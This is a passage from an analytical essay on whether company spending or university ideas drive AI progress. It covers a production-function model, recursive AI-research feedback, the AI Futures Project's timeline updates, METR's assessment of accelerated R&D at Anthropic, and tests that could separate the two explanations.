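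The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose A, L and E start at 1, and researchers and compute both triple every year, which is close to the recent rates that Cunningham and colleagues use. Set k to 1.5 and u to 0.5, so outside ideas supply a quarter of the growth. In the first year, g is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and methods triple. In the second year, the companies' effort and A have both tripled, so g is still 2.

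If compute triples every two years instead of every year, research effort grows by a factor of 2.08 a year. In the second year, g is 1.5 × 2.08 / 3 + 0.5 = 1.54, and A reaches 7.6 instead of 9. If the flow of outside ideas halves instead, u falls to 0.25 and A reaches 7.9.

The gap between the two cases widens with time. The table shows A after four years, both with the original values of k and u and with k at 0.5 and u at 1.5, so that outsiders supply three-quarters of the growth.

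| Case (illustrative) | Outsiders supply a quarter | Outsiders supply three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 81 | 81 |
| Compute growth halves | 40 | 63 |
| Flow of outside ideas halves | 70 | 38 |

Forecasters should worry more about chips than universities if they think outsiders supply a quarter of the ideas, and the reverse if they think the share is three-quarters. Nobody has measured the true share. After a loss of outside ideas, growth gradually returns to its old rate because companies find some of the missing improvements themselves, but methods stay permanently worse than they would have been. Slower compute growth, by contrast, keeps growth lower for as long as it lasts.

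The formula leaves out the delay before outside ideas reach frontier models. If that took five years, the last row would read 81 in both columns. The formula also understates the harm from slower compute growth, since companies would train smaller models as well as run fewer experiments, and the largest efficiency gains have grown with compute. On the other hand, it treats outside ideas as small, steady improvements, and losing one as important as attention could reduce progress far more than the table shows.

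### Could AI progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom are university economists, add a feedback loop. Better methods produce better models, which help researchers find better methods. They ask whether this loop could keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff or chips. It could if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

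The return to research is the rate at which methods improve divided by the rate at which research inputs grow. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, because making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

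To estimate the actual figure, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the true average is probably lower still because the staff probably overestimated their gain. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so the average may understate the current figure. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

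This model does not include universities as an input. It estimates the return to research by comparing all progress in methods with the growth of companies' staff and chips, so any outside ideas that companies used, including those from universities, count as returns on the companies' own research. Academic laboratories appear once, in an appendix, as an example of groups that develop methods for small training runs. If compute stopped growing, companies would have more reason to look for such methods, and university experience with them would become more valuable.

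The model also includes an economic loop, in which better AI systems bring in money that pays for more compute. This loop expresses the commercial explanation mathematically, but the team has not yet estimated its strength.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

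In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading company's revenue. The simplest version of the speed-up method assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The group also found that each 15-point rise on the Epoch index had coincided with a tenfold increase in revenue.

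All three methods gave similar dates, but they reveal little about what causes progress. They extrapolate results at the leading companies, which would look the same whether the underlying ideas came from Google or from Stanford. The full model also uses trends in compute and human labour, but has no separate term for university research. Such a forecast works as long as all the causes continue as before, but it would miss a shortage of ideas from outside the companies until the shortage had already slowed them down.

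### Why the forecasts moved in November

The group's forecast dates changed sharply after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

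That counts against forecasts based only on the size of training runs, but it doesn't favour universities, because the help came from Anthropic's own models, including several that outsiders couldn't use.

The estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration falls to 1.4-fold when the calculation includes every developer's models. The whole industry may therefore have sped up much less than Anthropic.

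In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some forecasters are overreacting.

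The philosopher Toby Ord expected the opposite. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Ord had argued that many recent gains came from letting models compute for longer on each question, which costs money every time someone uses them. Neither his forecast nor the AI Futures Project's depends much on what happens to universities. They disagree about how long companies can keep making progress by spending more and how much AI will help them.

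### AI systems that do AI research

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work that Claude did under human supervision. It is not independent evidence, because Anthropic wants to show rapid progress and used its own models to make the ratings.

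OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

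The best outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), had less favorable results. It gave research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects turned out much the same. Two projects are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

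*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the easy ones first. Later work by METR found this pattern in NanoGPT, the public contest in training speed that also produced the Muon optimiser. Each 1% gain in speed by human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour. Agents' first improvements cost less, but the agents stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

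The production function helps explain why large gains in individual productivity might produce smaller gains in overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If they were right, the effect would be like having 12 times as many researchers with the same compute for experiments, which would raise the companies' part of the formula by a factor of only 12^(1/3), or 2.3. That is close to METR's estimate of the overall acceleration, but the agreement means little because the exponent and the poll answers are both rough guesses.

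### Would automated research favour companies?

Research agents would probably give industry an advantage over academia, at least at first, because they need a lot of computing power, both to run and to test their ideas. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher, nearly the price of the eight-chip machine that a whole academic group might share. Companies can also use their best models before anyone else, and they need not publish what those models discover.

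According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's report that most research happens within the frontier laboratories. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. If that is right, universities lose access to the knowledge they would need to keep up.

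But public agents could also give universities the engineering help they have always lacked. A professor with a good idea and no engineering team can now have an agent write and test the code. If judgement about what to study became the scarce resource, universities would have plenty of it, though AI shows signs of improving at this too. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

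Tests of public models may not answer the question soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Where the two explanations make different predictions

The strongest versions of the two explanations lead to different expectations about events that could plausibly happen in the next decade.

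| Event | If company spending and competition drive progress | If university ideas drive progress |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sharply cut AI funding | Frontier models improve much more slowly within about two years | Companies keep improving models for several years by using published ideas more efficiently |
| Research grants and doctoral places keep falling | Little effect on frontier models | Fewer new methods, then slower progress, possibly not until the 2030s |
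| A government gives a university group a frontier-scale machine for several years | The group stays behind because it lacks customers and rivals | The group catches up and sometimes leads |
| Leading companies stop competing but keep their research budgets | Progress slows, especially on tasks customers pay for | Little changes |
| Someone invents a method as important as the Transformer | It comes from a company responding to costs or customers | It comes from a university, or from a company building directly on university theory |

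A funding crash is the most likely of these events, but it would be a poor test. University ideas also need someone to pay for the training runs, so progress would probably slow under either explanation. The publicly funded machine would be much more informative, because it would give academics the compute without the commercial pressure. Switzerland's Apertus project was a small version of this experiment, but it had too little compute to show whether a university could lead.

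The fourth event would separate the effects of competition from those of corporate basic research. If progress continued at the same speed after rivalry ended, money and talented staff would look more important than competition for customers. An agreement to slow development would not test this, because it would be meant to reduce progress directly.

The grants test may give results too late to be useful, because cuts made in 2026 might not affect products until the mid-2030s or later. If companies automate AI research in 2027, their AI systems may find the methods lost to the cuts long before the mid-2030s. If automation takes until the 2040s, companies will still need those methods and the people who would have been trained to find them.
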